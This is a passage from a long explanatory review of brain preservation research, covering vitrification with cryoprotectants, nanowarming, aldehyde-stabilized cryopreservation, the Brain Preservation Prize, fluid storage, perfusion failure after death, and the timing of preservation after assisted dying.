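The vitrified slices consumed oxygen at about three quarters of the normal rate (131 against 173). The figure for slices that were only soaked in the 59% solution was 135, so nearly all of the loss came from the cryoprotectant rather than vitrification itself. Under the electron microscope, some mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, were swollen at first but looked normal within an hour. Dendritic spines were about as numerous and as long as in untreated slices. This is reassuring after the 2004 finding that chilled neurons lose their spines, though counting them doesn't reveal whether each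 spine was in its original place.

The researchers also tested long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense use, which neuroscientists consider one of the mechanisms of learning. They stimulated a pathway in the hippocampus with two one-second bursts of 100 pulses. Nearly an hour later, the response was 138% of its original size in vitrified slices and 158% in untreated slices. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but with only seven vitrified slices and eight controls, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In a second pathway, the response rose to 148% in vitrified slices and 125% in controls.

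Other measurements were mixed. Neurons received spontaneous signals from their neighbours at the normal rate, so activity had restarted by itself after stopping completely. But one type of neuron needed more current than usual to fire, and synapses in one pathway responded less strongly to rapid bursts.

This experiment fills a gap in the evidence from cooled surgical patients, whose brains may still have been active during the operation. No neuron can fire in a glass at −196 °C, so whatever these slices needed to start working again must have been in their structure. But the experiment did not test whether a memory survived. Long-term potentiation shows that a synapse can still change, but not that it kept its earlier strength. If the old strengths had been scrambled, the memories would be gone even if the synapses all worked well.

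The slices also gave no evidence about long-term survival. Brain slices deteriorate after 10 to 15 hours in a dish even if they were never vitrified, so damage that takes days to kill a neuron would not have shown up.

### Whole mouse brains

German and colleagues then tried to vitrify whole mouse brains inside the skull. They could not soak a whole brain as they had soaked the slices, so they pumped V3 through its blood vessels. The walls of these vessels form the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood from entering the brain. Water crosses this barrier much faster than cryoprotectants do, so concentrated V3 in the vessels draws water out of the brain and dries it out.

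Gradual loading, which had worked for slices, shrank the brains to 45% of their normal weight, and their synapses no longer responded. Starting with full-strength V3 kept the brains at 56% of normal weight. The researchers then alternated full-strength V3 with a solution without V3, which let water back in. Enough of these cycles brought the brains back to normal weight, but they swelled badly when the researchers washed out the V3. The researchers settled on a compromise that left the brains at about 70% of normal weight, although individual brains varied widely.

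The brains stayed at −140 °C for one to eight days. After warming them and washing out the V3, the researchers cut slices from the hippocampus for testing. Only about one run in three produced usable slices. In the others, either the solution had not spread properly through the brain or the researchers detected no electrical activity.

In the successful brains, oxygen consumption matched that of the vitrified slices, and long-term potentiation was almost the same as in controls, at 125%. German and colleagues acknowledge that these results, which exclude the failures, may show the best case. The tests used slices of the hippocampus, so they can't show whether a whole brain could have resumed normal activity. The researchers warn against applying the results directly to large organs, and they see limited implications for cryonics because their mice had not suffered the damage that surrounds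 an ordinary death.

### Why size matters

Heat leaves a brain only through its surface, unless something carries it out from the inside. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance. A rough rule is

t ≈ d² / α

where *t* is the time, *d* is the distance from the centre to the surface, and *α* is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through a material. For tissue full of cryoprotectant, α is about 0.1 square millimetres per second.

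If a 350-micrometre slice is cooled from both faces, its centre is 0.175 mm from each cold surface, and the rule gives 0.3 seconds. German and colleagues cooled their slices only from below, at 130 °C per second, so a fall of 120 °C took just under a second.

A ball with the volume of a human brain, about 1.2 litres, has its centre 66 mm from the surface. For that distance the rule gives 12 hours, about 140,000 times as long as for the slice. A ball cools somewhat faster than this because it loses heat in every direction, but it still takes hours.

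Measurements on large bags of cryoprotectant agree. *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes* (Gangwar, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes vitrifying a three-litre bag 10.5 cm thick. Its centre cooled at about 0.45 °C per minute, and the whole procedure took 12.5 hours. The bag is a fair stand-in for a human brain because it has the same ratio of volume to surface area as a 1.2-litre ball, which is about the size of a human brain. At this rate, a human brain would cool about 17,000 times more slowly than German's slices and over 300 times more slowly than the mouse brains.

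The researchers spent most of those 12.5 hours preventing cracks. They held the bag at −122 °C, just above the glass transition, for more than eight hours. This gave the centre time to cool to the same temperature as the edge while the mixture was still fluid enough to relieve stress. They then cooled the bag to −150 °C at only 0.2 °C per minute to keep the temperature difference across it below 20 °C.

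Slow cooling works only with a solution that hardly ever forms ice. VS55, which has to cool at 2.5 °C per minute to avoid ice, froze in bags of every size that Gangwar and colleagues tried. The three-litre bag contained M22, which can cool as slowly as 0.1 °C per minute. A brain-sized object can therefore turn to glass if M22 reaches every part of it. However, according to the 2024 preprint by Gangwar and colleagues, the solution may reach only 92 to 94% of its full strength even in well-perfused tissue, which then has to cool considerably faster.

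### What M22 does to a brain

*Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* (Best, 2008) reports that the cryonics organisation Alcor has used M22 on its patients. M22 has an osmotic concentration about 100 times that of blood plasma, so it draws water out of the brain, which can lose half its weight or more. Cryonicists take this shrinkage as a good sign because it means the M22 has reached the tissue. But the mouse brains that shrank to 45% of their weight never worked again, and German and colleagues advise against maximal dehydration. For cryonics, though, whether the connections survive the shrinkage matters more than whether the brain still works.

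The most detailed evidence comes from *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* (2026), a preprint by Fahy and colleagues at 21st Century Medicine, the company that developed M22. Fahy and Robert McIntyre had already preserved the fine structure of whole rabbit and pig brains there by fixing them with chemicals before vitrification. In the 2026 study, Fahy and colleagues wanted to preserve brains without fixation, which kills cells.

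Researchers pumped M22 through rabbit brains for an hour, vitrified them, warmed them, and then fixed them for microscopy. They saw no visible ice damage. Synapses and some intact membranes were recognisable, but shrinkage had packed the tissue so tightly that it was hard to tell one nerve fibre from the next, and a broken fibre could look the same as a whole one.

In other rabbit brains, the researchers washed out some of the M22 before fixation to see whether the brains would return to their normal shape. The results depended on the concentration of M22 that remained. Full-strength M22 is a little over 9 moles per litre (M).

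| M22 left in the brain | Appearance under the electron microscope |
|---|---|
| Full strength | Severe shrinkage; synapses visible, but fibres hard to distinguish |
| 5M | Still considerably shrunken |
| 3M | Cells closer to their normal shape; clear synapses, but some unexplained gaps inside cells |
| 1M | Clear synapses, but some neurons had burst |

The results at 3M are encouraging, because the brain could not have regained so much of its normal appearance if shrinkage had torn its structure apart. But the images don't show that fibres can be followed through a block of the tissue, and Fahy and colleagues have not published a test of this.

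The researchers say the neurons at 1M burst because of how they removed the M22. Cells that still contained cryoprotectant took in water too fast. They say they have since prevented this, even when washing out all of the M22, by adding substances that hold back the water, but the data are not in the preprint. If the new method works, it would help answer the main objection to M22, because researchers could compare a fully rehydrated brain with one that had never been treated.

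The human evidence comes from one man, whom Wilkins identifies in *Wake Up Buddy* as L. Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing and friend of Fahy's who died in 2014. Coles was 73 and had terminal cancer. His brain was short of oxygen for two days before legal death, and perfusion began only after another three hours in the cold without circulation. These conditions make his case a more realistic test of cryonics than experiments on healthy laboratory rabbits.

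After his brain was perfused with M22, researchers took small samples from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and plunged them into liquid nitrogen. The samples were stored for four years and formed no ice during cooling or warming. Some were fixed with the M22 still inside, and under the electron microscope their cells and synapses looked dried-out but mostly intact. Fahy and colleagues rehydrated others by diluting the M22 to 75% or 66% of full strength, and the neurons regained their usual shapes.

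However, they examined the rehydrated human samples only with a light microscope, which can show a neuron's shape but not whether its synapses and thinnest branches are intact. The samples were also much smaller than a brain and cooled much faster, so they can't show whether ice or cracks formed in the middle of Coles's brain.

### Warming an organ from the inside

Reviving a vitrified brain would also require warming it without letting ice form. Heating from the surface is too slow and uneven for anything larger than about 3 millilitres, according to *Vitrification and Nanowarming of Kidneys* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2021). A human brain is about 400 times that volume.

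A group at the University of Minnesota has developed a method called nanowarming. Before vitrification, the researchers pump iron oxide nanoparticles into the organ's blood vessels along with the last of the cryoprotectant. To warm the organ, they place it in a coil that produces a rapidly alternating magnetic field, which heats the particles. Capillaries are so close together that the heat travels only a few hundredths of a millimetre, which takes milliseconds by the rule above. The rate of warming therefore does not depend on the size of the organ. Afterwards, the researchers wash out both the particles and the cryoprotectant.

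Han and colleagues nanowarmed rat kidneys that had been stored at −150 °C for up to 100 days. They transplanted the kidneys into five rats and removed the rats' own, so that each rat depended on the stored organ. All five survived the 30-day study. The kidneys worked poorly at first. Creatinine, a waste product that kidneys remove, built up in the blood for two or three days, then fell to the level in rats with fresh transplants by about the end of the second week.

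Best describes an earlier success in which a rabbit kidney was cooled to −135 °C and later kept an animal alive as its only kidney, but nobody managed to repeat this reliably. The Minnesota group's first nanowarmed kidneys warmed well but failed because VS55 had poisoned them. The group succeeded after switching to the less toxic VMP and improving how they loaded it.

Gangwar and colleagues then built a more powerful coil and used it to warm a bag holding two litres of M22 at 88 °C per minute, with almost no difference in temperature across the bag. The equipment could therefore warm the volume of a human brain, but the bag contained no tissue. They also vitrified pig livers, which were mostly free of ice, but did not rewarm them.

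In October 2026 the Minnesota group reported that it had done this with pig kidneys, which are about the same size as human ones. The kidneys had been at −150 °C for months, one for more than a year. They produced urine after nanowarming and transplantation into pigs, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The researchers have not yet shown that such a kidney can keep a pig alive over the long term. A pig kidney weighs around 100 grams (Phelan, 2026, *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*), less than a tenth of the weight of a human brain.

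Larger organs will also need far more nanoparticles. The two-litre test used about nine grams of iron, while *Scalable Purification of Iron Oxide Nanoparticles for Organ Cryopreservation and Transplantation* (2025) describes an improved method that purified 0.72 grams of particles in two and a half hours. Faster production looks like a solvable engineering problem, but it is harder to get enough cryoprotectant into a brain without poisoning it, drying it out or bursting its cells. Nanowarming also requires the particles to be in the blood vessels before vitrification, so it presumably can't help anyone already in cryonic storage.

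Best argues that if a rewarmed kidney can make urine, a brain with its structure and physiology restored should in principle be able to produce consciousness. That may be right, but a kidney can lose some of its cells and still do its job, because many of them do the same work and none stores anything personal. A brain that lost the same share might also wake up and work, but without some of the memories those cells and their connections held.

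## Fixing a brain with chemicals

Neuroscientists who want to photograph synapses usually begin by pumping an aldehyde, a small and highly reactive chemical, through the brain's blood vessels. Within minutes the aldehyde locks the cells' proteins in place. This step, called fixation, kills the brain, but it makes the brain much easier to fill with cryoprotectant without shrinking it. The combination has preserved a whole pig brain well enough for judges to follow its wiring in samples.

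### What an aldehyde does to proteins

Aldehydes react with some of the chemical groups that stick out from proteins. Glutaraldehyde has a reactive group at each end, so a single molecule can link two proteins. As these crosslinks multiply, they join the proteins to each other and to the cytoskeleton, the cell's internal scaffolding. Crosslinked enzymes stop working, including the ones that would otherwise digest a dying cell. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* reports that nearly all decay stops a few minutes after pumping starts. After an hour, the brain can sit at room temperature for days without changing much.

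Fixation preserves molecules as well as the outlines of cells. McKenzie and colleagues report that glutaraldehyde holds most proteins in place, though it can change their shape, and that most other large molecules should not wash out. Researchers can still identify many proteins in fixed tissue by attaching fluorescent antibodies to them, which matters if a future technician needs to know which receptors sit at each synapse. The uneven distribution of ions that lets a neuron fire is probably lost, as it is whenever a pump replaces the blood with another fluid.

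Fixation also alters the tissue it preserves. *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (Korogod, Petersen and Knott, 2015) compared chemically fixed mouse cortex with cortex frozen very rapidly under high pressure. The fixed tissue had less space between its cells and fewer docked vesicles, the packets of signalling molecules that wait at a synapse for the next spike. The wiring survives, but the number of docked vesicles helps indicate how strongly a synapse acts, so fixation may obscure some of the information that a wiring diagram leaves out. Rapid freezing preserves tissue more accurately, but it works only on very thin pieces because nobody can cool a whole brain that fast.

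### How ASC avoids shrinkage

Aurelia Song developed aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC) at 21st Century Medicine and published it with Greg Fahy in 2015, under the name Robert McIntyre. In Song (2026), *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, she recalls that neuroscientists could fix a brain almost instantly but had no plan for keeping it intact for a century, while cryonicists could store a brain indefinitely but struggled to get cryoprotectant into it without damage.

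Fixing the brain first lets a cryonics team add the cryoprotectant slowly and near room temperature, where the solution is less viscous and spreads more easily. With an unfixed brain, the team has to work quickly and in the cold to limit decay and poisoning from the cryoprotectant, but fixed cells are already dead and no longer decaying.

Song found that even very long perfusion dried the brain out, because the blood-brain barrier still let water out faster than it let cryoprotectant in. The published method adds sodium dodecyl sulphate, a detergent that makes the barrier leakier. Fixation probably also helps by strengthening membranes and blood vessels, but McKenzie and colleagues say the mechanism is not fully established. Tissue may also need a long time in fixative before it resists shrinkage by itself. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues,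 2026) cites one study in which rat brain tissue withstood osmotic stress after 24 hours in glutaraldehyde, and others in which tissue fixed for four hours or less was still sensitive.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Connection. Surgeons connect a pump to the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, of an unconscious animal.
2. Washout. The pump rinses the blood out of the vessels.
3. Fixation. It delivers 3% glutaraldehyde. The detergent opens the barrier for the next step.
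4. Loading. The team gradually raises the concentration of ethylene glycol to 65%.
5. Storage. The team takes the brain out of the skull and cools it to −135 °C, at which it is a solid glass.

A later version of the procedure took nine hours in a rat, from washout to the end of loading. Song needed about nine months to make ASC work in rabbits, then adapted it to pigs in a day.

To check the result, researchers rewarm the brain, slice it and wash the ethylene glycol out of the slices. The rabbit brains had not visibly shrunk, and under the electron microscope they looked almost identical to brains that had only been fixed. Vitrification therefore added little damage beyond that caused by fixation. The comparison can't be used to measure damage from fixation itself, since both sets of brains were fixed.

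Nobody has stored such a brain for a century, so the case for doing it rests on chemistry. By the rule that each 10 °C drop halves the speed of reactions, a century at −135 °C does as much harm as 19 hours at room temperature. A fixed brain tolerates days at room temperature, which leaves plenty of margin. A freezer failure would also do less harm than it would to an unfixed brain, provided someone noticed within a few days.

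### The Brain Preservation Prize

In 2010 Kenneth Hayworth, co-founder of the non-profit Brain Preservation Foundation, launched a competition for a method of preserving a brain so that a researcher can trace each synapse back to the neurons it joins. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf pledged $100,000 in prize money. The foundation's *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010) required a winning method to keep every neuron's branches and every synapse intact and traceable across a whole brain, in a form that would last more than a century. A quarter of the money was for preserving the brain of a mouse or similar small mammal, and the rest was for preserving that of a large mammal, such as a pig.

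The original rules required a survey of the whole brain, cut every millimetre, which would mean imaging 30 to 50 cut faces in a pig. They also required at least three small blocks, each at least 10 micrometres on every side, in which the judges could follow every branch in three dimensions. Each team had to preserve one brain on its own and a second in front of a foundation representative, then publish the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The foundation kept the right to change the tests.

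Hayworth flew to 21st Century Medicine's laboratory in California in September 2015. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that he and Michael Shermer, one of its advisers, watched the whole procedure on a live rabbit. Hayworth saw the brain go into the freezer and come out the next day as a solid glass. He sealed samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he had to leave them unattended, and later cut and imaged them himself at the Janelia research campus. Song recalls that she also preserved a pig under his supervision during the same three-day visit. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* confirms that he saw the pig brain rewarmed and dissected, but doesn't mention him watching the perfusion.

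The three-dimensional images came from a microscope that shaves a thin layer off a sample with a beam of ions, photographs the fresh surface with electrons, and repeats. Hayworth used it at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. Song gives the width of a typical synapse as about 100 nanometres, which is several pixels even in the coarser images. Hayworth and the other judge, the Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the stacks of images.

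The team won $26,735 for the rabbit brain in February 2016. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* describes a close race with Shawn Mikula of the Max Planck Institute, who had fixed a mouse brain and embedded it in plastic. Hayworth disqualified Mikula's entry after finding damage in the brain's core. He then spent four months on the rabbit brain, photographing hundreds of regions in two dimensions and three regions in three dimensions. The team won a further $80,000 for the pig brain in 2018.

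The evidence that the pig's brain was well preserved is weaker than the prize might suggest. Hayworth pseudo-randomly chose one site in each of four slices and imaged it at 16 nanometres, although the 2010 rules had asked for a resolution better than 10 nanometres. Together, the four imaged volumes would fit in a cube 28 micrometres wide, narrower than most human hairs. If a quarter of the brain had been badly preserved, there would still have been about a one in three chance that four random sites all looked good. But Hayworth also imaged several other regions, with similar results, and saw no ice damage when he cut up the brain. The worst flaw he reported was some abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which didn't seem to interfere with tracing.

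The foundation had also helped fund the experiments, so it was not a disinterested judge. But it released the images and the three-dimensional data, so anyone who doubts the verdict can try to trace the neurons. The prize is good evidence that ASC can preserve the wiring of a large brain, but weaker evidence that it does so throughout the brain or every time.

Both animals were alive, healthy and unconscious when the fixative reached their brains, and their hearts had supplied those brains with oxygen until the pump took over. No country lets a team do this to a person, so a human brain could be fixed only after the heart had stopped. By then it would have damage that the prize did not cover.

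Hayworth himself opposed offering ASC to people on this evidence. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, he called for other laboratories to repeat the result in healthy animals, then for tests in animals under the conditions of a real death, and then for clinical trials with biopsies to check how well each patient's brain was preserved.

### Storing a fixed brain without deep cold

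Fixation stops decay so well that deep cold may not be necessary. In fluid preservation, technicians fix the brain and keep it in a jar of preservative, at room temperature or in a refrigerator. Brain banks, which store brains for medical research, hold tens of thousands of human brains this way. The method is cheap and keeps working during a power cut.

McKenzie and colleagues, who favour research into fluid preservation, compare a fixed brain to a set of connected gels. Crosslinks form mainly between proteins at first, but over time they hold a wider range of molecules in place. The paper includes light-microscope images of human cortex stored in fixative for 25 years, in which stains still reveal intact neurons. Such images can't show whether every synapse is traceable.

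A minority of studies have found damage from storage, possibly because fats and other molecules without crosslinks slowly drift. After years in storage, some proteins also no longer bind antibodies. This may only be because further crosslinks have hidden the proteins, but other chemical changes are possible. The 2024 research roadmap *Biostasis* calls it "far from guaranteed" that storage in fluid would preserve cells and their molecules for centuries, and proposes testing this by ageing fixed brains artificially with heat.

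Song has done a small test of this kind. She fixed a rat's brain, loaded it with cryoprotectant, cut it in half, and kept one half at −32 °C and the other in an oven at 60 °C for 12 hours. Andrew Critch, a potential funder, chose the slices for imaging at random and judged the two halves almost equally well preserved. By the earlier rule of thumb, though, 12 hours at 60 °C is equivalent to only about eight days at room temperature.

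Storing a fixed brain in an ordinary freezer is a compromise. Garrood and colleagues, some of whom work at the same company as McKenzie, took three donated human brains that had been in formalin, a formaldehyde solution, for at least a month. They soaked the brains in rising concentrations of ethylene glycol, with sugar in the last bath, and tracked its spread with CT scans. The ethylene glycol took 276 days to spread evenly, and it moved more slowly through the white matter, which is full of fatty myelin. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, as it does for heat, but molecules spread through tissue hundreds of times more slowly than heat does, which is why ASC uses the blood vessels instead.

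After two months at −20 °C, one of the brains was firm but had no visible ice. The solution stays liquid at that temperature, so the brain doesn't turn to glass and can't crack as glass does. By the rule of thumb, a century in such a freezer is equivalent to about six years at room temperature, and fixed tissue has kept its general appearance for much longer than that.

Garrood and colleagues examined samples from two dog brains under a microscope, but not the human brains. The first dog's samples spent only three days in the final solution before freezing, and holes of up to 10 micrometres appeared in the white matter, probably because of ice. They gave the second dog's samples more time and added glutaraldehyde. Two raters who didn't know which of these samples had been in the freezer scored the freezer samples no worse than the controls, but with six samples in each group, they could have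 missed a small or moderate difference.

A brain embedded in plastic would need neither a freezer nor a jar. Technicians replace the water in fixed tissue with resin, then harden the resin into a block that should last a very long time without maintenance. But this process removes some of the brain's fats, and nobody knows how to fill a whole human brain with epoxy resin without first cutting it up.

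### The objection that a fixed brain is dead

Many cryonicists dislike fixation because they hope to wake up in their own repaired bodies, which glutaraldehyde makes much harder. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* acknowledges that the result is "a very, very dead brain" that can't regain its biological function. Warming the brain would leave it fixed. To revive the tissue, future technicians would have to undo an immense number of crosslinks without disturbing what the crosslinks hold in place, and McKenzie and colleagues consider this well beyond current technology.

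Hayworth answers that the structure is what matters, because an emulation built from a scan would not need the dead tissue to work again. He calls ASC "cryonics for uploaders". Someone who thinks emulation is impossible, or that the emulation would be a different person, has much less reason to choose ASC. The foundation accepts that such people will see it as expensive embalming.

If a preserved brain can be revived, researchers can also test directly whether its memories survived. If they vitrified an animal, revived it and found that it still knew its way through a maze, they would have shown that the method preserves memory, without having to settle where in the brain the memory was or which molecules matter. A fixed brain can never be revived for such a test. Until someone learns to read memories from dead tissue, researchers can judge a fixed brain only by its structure and chemistry,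 and they may be checking the wrong details.

Hayworth replies that demanding revival first would condemn everyone who dies before revival is possible. He compares preservation to storing DNA from endangered species before anyone can bring a species back. This is a reasonable argument for preserving people under uncertainty, but it applies equally to vitrification without fixation, so it gives no reason to choose one method over the other.

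### Fixation compared with pure vitrification

| | ASC | Vitrification without fixation | Fluid preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Judges traced neurons in samples from a rabbit and a pig | Not shown in any whole brain | Likely after prompt fixation, but not shown in a whole human brain |
| Viability | None | Mouse hippocampus regained electrical activity | None |
| Storage temperature | −135 °C | Usually −130 to −196 °C | Room temperature or refrigerator; −20 °C with cryoprotectant |
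| Effect of a few days' warming | Probably slight | Severe decay | None to speak of |
| Storage behind the evidence | One night for the prize-winning rabbit | Up to eight days for mouse brains; four years for small human samples | Decades for human tissue |

Pure vitrification has so far failed the test that ASC passed. Hayworth says that a protocol supposedly similar to the one cryonics companies used didn't meet his minimum expectations, even in a laboratory animal under ideal conditions. He leaves open whether it had damaged the wiring or only compressed it too tightly for anyone to see. Fahy's 2026 experiments make compression more plausible, because the rabbit brains partly regained their shape when he diluted the M22. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on that work, still found places in the best images where its author couldn't tell one large nerve fibre from two small ones.

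The advantage of vitrification is that cells can survive it, as German and colleagues showed with slices of mouse brain. This matters less to a person choosing today, because nobody can yet rewarm a whole human brain into working order. Either method would leave the person dependent on future technology, and only ASC has evidence that it preserves the wiring of a whole large brain. If Fahy's team can wash out all of the M22 and then trace neurons at randomly chosen sites, vitrification will have matched ASC in preserving structure while keeping the possibility of reviving the tissue itself.

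## From deathbed to long-term storage

Unlike the animals used to win the Brain Preservation Prize, a person has to be legally dead before preservation begins. By then, the brain has gone without enough oxygen for minutes, hours or days. In practice, this delay probably matters more than the choice between fixation and vitrification.

### One planned death

*Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a case report, describes a patient who died by assisted suicide at home after consenting to an examination of her brain. An independent physician certified a non-natural death, and the police and the public prosecutor then had to release the body. Staff at the pathology department had it at 0 °C within six hours.

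The autopsy took place the next morning, 20 hours after death. Pathologists removed the brain, left it in cold fixative for two weeks, and took a core 0.75 mm wide from the back. Under the electron microscope they could still make out synapses and vesicles, but the tissue around them was full of small holes.

That death was planned, and the delay was still 20 hours. Natural deaths are usually worse, because circulation and breathing often fail slowly, damaging the brain before anyone can declare death. L. Stephen Coles, whose brain supplied Fahy's human samples, was short of oxygen for two days before legal death. Max Harms, an AI researcher, has long supported cryonics and so has no reason to exaggerate the problem. In *Nectome*, he thinks it very likely that most cryonics clients are cryopreserved more than a day after legal death.

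### How blocked vessels keep preservatives out

Ischemia is a lack of blood flow and the damage that follows. The brain stores very little energy, so within minutes of the heart stopping, brain cells can no longer pump out sodium. Sodium and water flow in, and the cells swell. Enzymes also begin to digest the cells from within.

Preservation has a further problem, because both fixative and cryoprotectant have to travel through the blood vessels. Doctors who treat strokes and heart attacks know that the smallest vessels can stay blocked even after they reopen the artery that feeds them. They call this "no-reflow". Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking*, describe several causes that probably act together:

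- Blood clots inside the vessels.
- Cells wrapped around the capillaries contract and narrow them.
- The fluid that surrounds the brain seeps into the tissue, starting two or three minutes after circulation stops and peaking at about seven minutes. Support cells called astrocytes swell and squeeze the capillaries from outside.
- The vessel walls start to leak, so fluid pumped into them escapes into the tissue and makes it swell further.

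In a 1968 experiment on rabbits, 10 to 15 minutes without blood flow left some areas of the brain completely blocked while neighbouring areas were still open. If a cryonics team pumps cryoprotectant into a brain in this state, it doesn't reach the blocked areas, so they freeze.

Garrood and colleagues pumped formalin into the brains of 77 body donors. Perfusion was patchy in nearly every brain. The longer the delay after death, the worse the brain looked from outside, but delay accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. In CT scans of a smaller group, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Under the microscope, the larger vessels were often clear while the capillaries beside them were still full of blood cells, so a brain can look well perfused when much of it is not.

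Pumping harder is not a safe solution. In 14 of 66 donors, nervous tissue suddenly bulged out of the spinal canal during the procedure, a sign that the brain was swelling. Most of the donors had probably been dead for a day or more, so these results show how bad the damage can be after a late start, but not how quickly it begins.

*Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) reviews possible remedies, including drugs that prevent or dissolve clots, drugs that widen vessels, detergents, and cooling. Many might help, but each has drawbacks. A detergent that clears a vessel can also damage the membranes that must be visible under a microscope. Cooling slows all the damage, but a brain inside a skull takes time to cool. A blood thinner works best if the patient receives it before death, while the heart can still pump it around the body.

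### Nectome and the limit on delay

Aurelia Song co-founded Nectome, a company in Oregon, to offer fixation to people. She originally thought a team would have about two hours after death, long enough to work with ordinary hospices. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, she describes the case that came closest to succeeding.

The patient was a 46-year-old man with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. He had an assisted death and donated his body to research. Song began perfusing it about 90 minutes after he died. Some regions of his brain received no fixative. Even in a well-perfused region, fluid had collected around a capillary and the surrounding tissue was indistinct. Kenneth Hayworth, who had judged the prize, looked at the images and did not think the tissue was traceable.

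Song believes this is the best-preserved whole human brain in the world. She says every other human brain she has preserved after an appreciable delay was also untraceable. She gave up on the hospice plan and went back to working with animals.

Experiments on rats led her team to adopt the blood thinner heparin and a limit of twelve minutes. The team then practised on pig carcasses to make the surgery faster. According to Harms, preserving a pig took 22 minutes in 2021, even with two assistants. Song's best recorded time for the surgery is now four and a half minutes.

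In March 2026, Nectome published a preprint on pigs preserved after their hearts had stopped. Its three-dimensional electron microscope images show samples in which the wiring appears traceable, and its lower-resolution images show good preservation over a larger area. Song also compares a well-preserved brain with a poorly preserved one that has large white gaps, and attributes the difference to a delay of only a few minutes.

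The preprint's abstract, reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, gives a limit of about 14 minutes from cardiac arrest to the start of the blood washout, so the surgery has to be finished within that time. Nectome's figure of twelve minutes comes from the rats and leaves a small margin. Song (2026) adds in *Less Dead* that it applies after a quick death from respiratory failure, so a slow death could leave less time.

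Neither number should be treated as exact. One critical reader counted five pigs in the preprint. Perfusion failed in the first two because of misplaced tubes and succeeded in the other three, the last after a gap of 14 minutes. If that count is right, the experiment shows that preservation can succeed after a 14-minute gap in a young, healthy pig. Researchers would need many more animals to find out how often it succeeds, or how quickly the odds fall with longer gaps.

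In 2019, researchers restored circulation in the small vessels of pig brains, along with some cellular activity, four hours after death. This seems to conflict with such a short limit, but according to Garrood and colleagues, the researchers had begun perfusing the heads after only about ten minutes. The experiment therefore suggests that a brain flushed early can tolerate a long wait afterwards, but not that the flush itself can be delayed.

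Nectome also demonstrated its method on a rat for Andrew Critch, the potential funder who later compared the chilled and heated halves of the rat's brain. The rat received heparin and then drugs that imitated an assisted death. After its heart stopped, Song waited five minutes before starting the washout, to simulate the time surgery would take on a larger animal. Critch consulted several neuroscientists, judged the brain traceable, and recommended an investment of $550,000, which Nectome has received.

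This was a fair test of whether the team could do the procedure in front of a witness, but a weaker test of the time limit, because five minutes is well within it. Song's published sample images from the rat are also of single thin slices, and she criticises cryonicists for relying on single images without three-dimensional analysis.

### Soaking a brain in fixative

Most brain banks remove the brain and immerse it in fixative, which soaks in from the surface, rather than delivering the fixative through the blood vessels. This method is cheap and works even if capillaries are blocked, but the centre of the brain keeps decaying until the fixative reaches it.

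Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*, found that immersion prevents cells from disintegrating and preserves many fine structures, at least near the surface. But they warn that imperfect preservation is common in banked brains and makes electron microscope images hard to interpret. The assisted-dying patient's biopsy came from the tip of the brain's rear lobe, which fixative reaches early, so tissue deeper in her brain may well have been less well preserved.

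In their study of body donors, Garrood and colleagues compared perfused samples with samples from 36 brains that had only been immersed. On a 0-to-3 scale of how clear the blood vessels were, the perfused samples averaged 1.59 and the immersed ones 0.42. This confirms that perfusion pushes blood out of the vessels, but the scale does not measure how many synapses survived.

Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit in Oregon formerly called Oregon Brain Preservation, is much more optimistic than Song about starting preservation late. In *Services*, it states that preservation may still be good enough 24 to 48 hours after legal death, especially if the body stays cool. It concedes that this timeline is not well established and that brains vary for unknown reasons.

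The disagreement is partly about standards. Song regards a brain as lost to her method if nobody can trace its wiring with today's microscopes. Others in the field accept traceable wiring as proof of success but don't take untraceable wiring as proof of failure. Even so, a customer needs some reason to believe the information is still there, and there is much less reason to believe this when large regions of the brain are unfixed.

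### Why preservation has to wait for death

Heart surgeons connect a patient to a pump while the heart is still beating, much as Song did with her prize-winning animals. But pumping fixative into a living person would kill them, and the patient's consent is generally not a legal defence.

Assisted-dying laws create a narrow exception. In Oregon, a doctor may prescribe lethal drugs, but the patient has to take them without help. A preservation team can't touch the patient until someone has declared death. A legislature could in theory allow preservation itself as a way of dying, but a member of Nectome's staff says nobody has seriously considered it.

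Assisted dying still helps enormously, because it fixes the time and place of death. Harms describes how it would work for a Nectome client in Oregon:

1. Eligibility. Two doctors agree that the client has less than six months to live.
2. Requests. The client asks verbally, then in writing before witnesses, then verbally again, at least 15 days after the first request.
3. Arrival. The client and family stay at Nectome's preservation centre, a converted house with an operating room.
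4. Death. The client mixes and drinks the drugs, which cost about $700, and falls asleep within minutes. A nurse monitors the heartbeat and declares death, perhaps 50 minutes later.
5. Preservation. The team moves the body to the operating room, connects tubes to the arteries at the heart, washes out the blood and pumps in fixative.

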